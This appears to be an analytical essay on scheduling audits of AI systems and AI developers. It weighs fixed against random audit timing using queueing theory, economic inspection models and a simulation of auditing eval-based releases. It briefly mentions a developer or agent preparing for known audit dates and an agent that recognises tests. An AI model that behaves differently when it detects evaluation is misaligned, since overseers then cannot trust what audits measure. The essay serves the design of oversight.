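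Suppose the refund agent mishandles 1% of conversations on weekdays and 4% at weekends, when no staff are there to answer its questions. If it is equally busy every day, its average over the week is 1.86%. Auditors who come exactly every 13 weeks always come on the same day of the week. If that day is Tuesday, they will record 1% at every visit and underestimate the weekly average however many times they visit.

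Audits at a constant random rate avoid this problem. Wolff (1982), in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, proved that the share of observations made this way that find a system in a given state approaches the share of time the system spends in that state. Wolff had queues in mind, where the observers are arriving customers, but the theorem applies to any system. In the example, the share of audits that fall on a weekend approaches two sevenths, so the audits' average approaches 1.86%.

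The main step of the proof divides time into slices of length d, with audits arriving at rate μ. Each slice has a chance μd of containing an audit, whatever the system is doing. The expected number of audits that find the agent in its weekend state is therefore μ times the expected time it spends in that state. The rest of the proof shows that the actual counts approach these expectations.

Averages from randomly timed audits settle slowly when audits are rare. With four audits a year, there is a 26% chance that none falls on a weekend. Even if each audit measures that day's failure rate exactly, the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 points would take about 46 audits, or more than eleven years at that rate.

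Other ways to remove the bias have smaller drawbacks. Auditing every 92 days instead of every 91 moves each audit one weekday later, so seven audits cover the whole week. Auditors could also sample conversations from the whole quarter's log. Or they could audit on one random day in each quarter, which makes every day equally likely and so works for cycles of any length, including unnoticed ones. This schedule also adds far less risk than a memoryless one.

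A memoryless schedule has a measurement advantage only when the system's state depends on when the last audit took place, as the example system's hazard does. On any schedule with an average gap of three months, that hazard averages 0.004 per month just before an audit. Its true average is 0.0025 on the fixed schedule, 0.00275 with one random day per quarter, and 0.004 on the memoryless schedule. Readings taken just before each audit resets the hazard are therefore too high on the first two schedules and correct on the memoryless one, but only because the true average hazard is higher there.

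Wolff's theorem requires lack of anticipation, which means that at every moment the timing of future audits is independent of what the system has done so far. The condition still allows audits to change the system, for instance by resetting it. It fails if auditors come because of complaints, or if the shop learns the date and puts its best staff on duty that day. Wolff adds that it typically fails for schedules that are not memoryless, because their audits in effect "anticipate themselves". On a fixed schedule, for example, a badly drifted agent is a sign that the next audit is close.

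*On Arrivals That See Time Averages* gives a weaker condition, that the chance of an audit at any moment must not depend on the system's state. This condition is both necessary and sufficient once the system has settled into a steady pattern. Auditing on one random day per quarter meets it for the day of the week but not for drift. Both conditions concern only the timing of audits, so meeting them does not help against an agent that recognises tests.

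### When the audited company can prepare

So far we have assumed that the shop does not react to the audit schedule. In practice, it decides how carefully to check updates, clear the agent's memory and follow up complaints, and it may take less care when no audit is near. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) warns that a predictable schedule gives AI developers time to curate documents or influence how staff behave.

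Fish sellers reacted this way in a field trial that varied how inspectors monitored hake sales. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports that vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. Under predictable schedules, the share of vendors who froze their fish, another way around the rules, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second, which is consistent with vendors learning the schedule.

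### A model of reputation

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose product quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random, but more effort makes high quality more likely. Nobody outside the firm sees its effort, and its income depends on its reputation, meaning the public's estimate of the product's quality. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone. A regulator commits to an inspection schedule, pays for each inspection, and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

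Let T be the time until the next inspection, r the interest rate, λ the rate at which quality changes, and k the cost of effort relative to the income from a perfect reputation. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment,

average of exp(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ.

Effort today is rewarded at the next inspection, and only if quality has not changed again by then. The incentive to work is therefore weak when that inspection is far off.

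With a fixed schedule, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is a full interval away. The interval can be at most ln(1/q)/(r + λ) if the firm is to keep working even then. For the rest of the interval the incentive is stronger than it needs to be, so the regulator pays for more inspections than are necessary to keep the firm working. Inspections at a constant random rate of (r + λ)q/(1 − q) give exactly enough incentive at every moment. The average gap between them is always longer than the longest fixed interval that works, because (1 − q)/q is greater than ln(1/q).

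If q is 0.5 and r + λ is one third per month, fixed audits have to come every 2.1 months, while random ones can be three months apart on average. Random timing then saves the shop 1.8 audits a year. But if each audit also resets the refund agent, and the agent drifts even when the shop makes full effort, the fixed schedule leads to 0.024 expected failures a year and the random one to 0.048. With audits at €1,000 and failures at €200,000, the fixed schedule costs about €10,700 a year and the random one €13,600, because the extra failures from drift cost more than the saved audits.

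The best schedule also changes if the regulator values the information itself, for example to steer customers towards better firms. Inspecting again soon after an inspection reveals little, so it is worth waiting until quality has become uncertain again. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when information is the main concern, and that a constant random rate is best when only effort matters.

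When both matter, the best schedule can combine the two. It starts with a quiet period, when there are no inspections, followed by a possible inspection on the day that period ends and then random inspections at a constant rate. With the numbers above and a quiet period of one month, the regulator would inspect with 40% probability at the end of the month and at a rate of one third per month afterwards. The chance of an inspection at the end of the month gives the firm a reason to keep working during the quiet period.

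Varas and colleagues think fixed dates are likely to suit safety inspections, such as the periodic inspection of aircraft, because finding a hazard in time can prevent a disaster.

### A model of breakthroughs and breakdowns

In another economic model, a worker runs a project that can end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Breakthroughs arrive at rate G while the worker makes an effort, and breakdowns arrive at rate B while the worker shirks. An inspection reveals any past shirking, and the employer ends the project if there has been any. The employer commits to the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker from shirking.

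Fixed inspections are cheapest when G is greater than B, as in a start-up looking for a discovery. A memoryless schedule is cheapest when B is greater, as for someone guarding a nuclear plant. The two schedules cost the same when the rates are equal.

The difference comes from how shirking affects the project's length. A guard who shirks may cause a breakdown long before a distant inspection, so the threat of that inspection has little effect. An early inspection is a much stronger threat, so it is worth spreading the dates out to include some early ones. But if inspections came either very early or very late, a guard who had got past the early dates would know it was safe to shirk. A constant rate of inspection keeps the threat the same at all times. In a start-up, by contrast, shirking delays the breakthrough and prolongs the project, so the founder expects to still be there when a distant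 inspection comes.

The choice of schedule can greatly affect the cost. Suppose working is worth half as much to the worker as shirking with no inspections. If the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the project ends is twice as high under shirking as under work, memoryless inspections cost 17% less than the best fixed ones. If the sum is half as high under shirking, they cost 50% more.

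These results assume that inspections detect all past shirking. If evidence of shirking appears only gradually, a second inspection soon after a clean one is unlikely to find anything, so there is reason to space inspections out. In that case, fixed dates remain cheapest even for some maintenance work. If shirking greatly increases the risk of a breakdown, the best schedule again starts with a period without inspections, followed by a possible inspection at the end of that period and a constant rate of inspection after that.

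The main difference between the two models is that an inspection reveals only current quality in the reputation model, but in the project model it can also reveal earlier neglect, which late effort cannot undo. If the evidence of neglect disappears quickly once the worker resumes work, last-minute preparation is effective and random dates become best. For an AI system, how long the evidence lasts depends largely on records. An auditor with complete logs that the company cannot edit loses less by announcing the date than one who can examine only the current system.

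### How well the models fit an AI developer

Looking after a refund agent is mostly maintenance, since effort prevents failures and rarely produces a breakthrough. The project model therefore gives some support to auditing the shop at random times. A leading AI developer does maintenance and also seeks breakthroughs, often with the same engineers. The project model does not cover an organisation that could neglect its monitoring to finish its next AI model sooner.

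The reputation model doesn't include fines, and in its basic form inspections are the only source of news. AI failures often become public without an audit, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did within days. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would shift the best schedule towards fixed dates, while the effect of outside news would depend on the kind of news.

Self-reporting can also favour fixed dates. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a company that can voluntarily disclose that it is breaking the rules. In this model, an inspector can achieve maximum compliance with fixed inspections, which stop while the company is reporting a breach. AI developers already disclose some of their incidents, though an inspector would need good reason to believe that they disclose all of them.

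Both the reputation model and the project model assume that the inspector can commit to a schedule. Committing is harder with random dates, because a company that has gone six months without an audit can't tell whether it has been unlucky in the draw or the auditor has stopped coming. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator with many firms could commit to inspecting a certain fraction of them in every period. That would work for thousands of shops but not for the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.

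Unannounced audits are also harder to carry out. Charnock and colleagues point out that an unannounced visit to an AI developer may require vetted assessors, managed devices and staff at short notice, and could interrupt a large training run. They see less value in surprise when what is being assessed is hard to manipulate. They prefer assessors who stay permanently, and suggest regular reviews and reviews after major changes as a stopgap.

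Real inspections provide little evidence on whether random dates work better than fixed ones. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which US workplaces that received random safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected ones. Because the comparison group had no inspections, inspections on fixed dates might have reduced injuries as much.

### Auditing a random share of changes

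Random selection can also apply to changes instead of dates. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a team that tests each change to an AI product offline, using evals. The team releases a change immediately if it does well enough, and runs an A/B test if the result is unclear. An A/B test gives the change to some users and not others and compares the outcomes. Without this test, the team never learns whether the changes it released immediately helped users. Schultzberg proposes auditing a random share of these immediate releases with an A/B test.

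In the simulation, the team considers 150 changes per period and releases about 19 of them on evals alone, under a rule meant to keep the harmful share below 10%. From the seventh period on, the largest eval gains go with worse results for users. Without audits, 31% of the changes released on evals alone are then harmful, about six per period. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detects this shift in only 1.7% of runs, because most of the harm comes from changes that never reach those tests.

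With an audit rate of 0.4, the team detects the break in 96% of runs, a median of 3.5 periods after it begins. Harmful releases after the break fall from 59 to 23 per run. The audits raise a false alarm before the break in 2.5% of runs.

The rate of 0.4 is a share of released changes, so it means seven or eight audits per period, and detection typically takes about 27 audits. A shop with four audits a year would need almost seven years to do that many. Each change has the same chance of an audit regardless of what happened to the previous one, which is the equivalent of a memoryless schedule. But Schultzberg did not compare random selection with a fixed rule, such as auditing two changes out of every five in rotation, so the 96% is evidence for auditing these changes, but not for choosing them at random. Random selection does make the audited changes representative, and it prevents a team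 from taking extra care over changes it knows will be audited.

### A minimum gap, then a constant rate

An organization that wants some surprise without the full risk of a memoryless schedule can set a minimum gap after each audit and then let the next one occur at random, at a constant rate. If the minimum gap is one month and the average gap is three, the random part of the wait averages two months, so the rate after the first month is one half per month.

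The standard deviation of the gaps is also two months, because the fixed month adds no variation. Their coefficient of variation (CV) is therefore 2/3, and the mean time since the last reset is

3 × (1 + 4/9)/2 = 2.17 months.

The example system's average hazard is then 0.00317 per month, or 0.038 expected failures a year. That is 44% of the way from the hazard under the fixed schedule to the hazard under the memoryless one.

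| Minimum gap, months | Audit rate after the gap, per month | CV | Share of time when no audit can come | Gaps longer than six months | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (memoryless) | 0.33 | 1 | 0% | 13.5% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 8.2% | 0.038 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.032 |
| 3 (fixed) | – | 0 | All but the audit dates | 0% | 0.030 |

A minimum gap of one month removes more than half of the extra risk, but the shop then knows for a third of the time that no audit can come. With the numbers used for the reputation model, the condition for full effort would fail for about the first two weeks after each audit. Adding a 40% chance of an audit at the end of the quiet month, followed by a rate of one third per month as in that model, would restore the incentive. But expected failures would be 0.045 a year, even with a slightly shorter average gap of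 2.8 months, so most of the reduction in risk would be lost.

The shop can avoid much of this trade-off by separating tests from resets. The extra risk of random timing comes from irregular resets, but only the tests need to be irregular to provide surprise and unbiased measurements. The shop could reset the agent exactly every three months and add short, unannounced tests at random times, at a constant average rate. Those tests would measure the agent's true average hazard of 0.0025 per month, and the expected number of failures would stay at 0.030 a year, or fall if the tests led to repairs. Compared with this, random resets with a one-month minimum gap cause 0.008 more failures a year, which cost €1,600. For the same money, the shop could buy four unannounced tests a year at €400 each.
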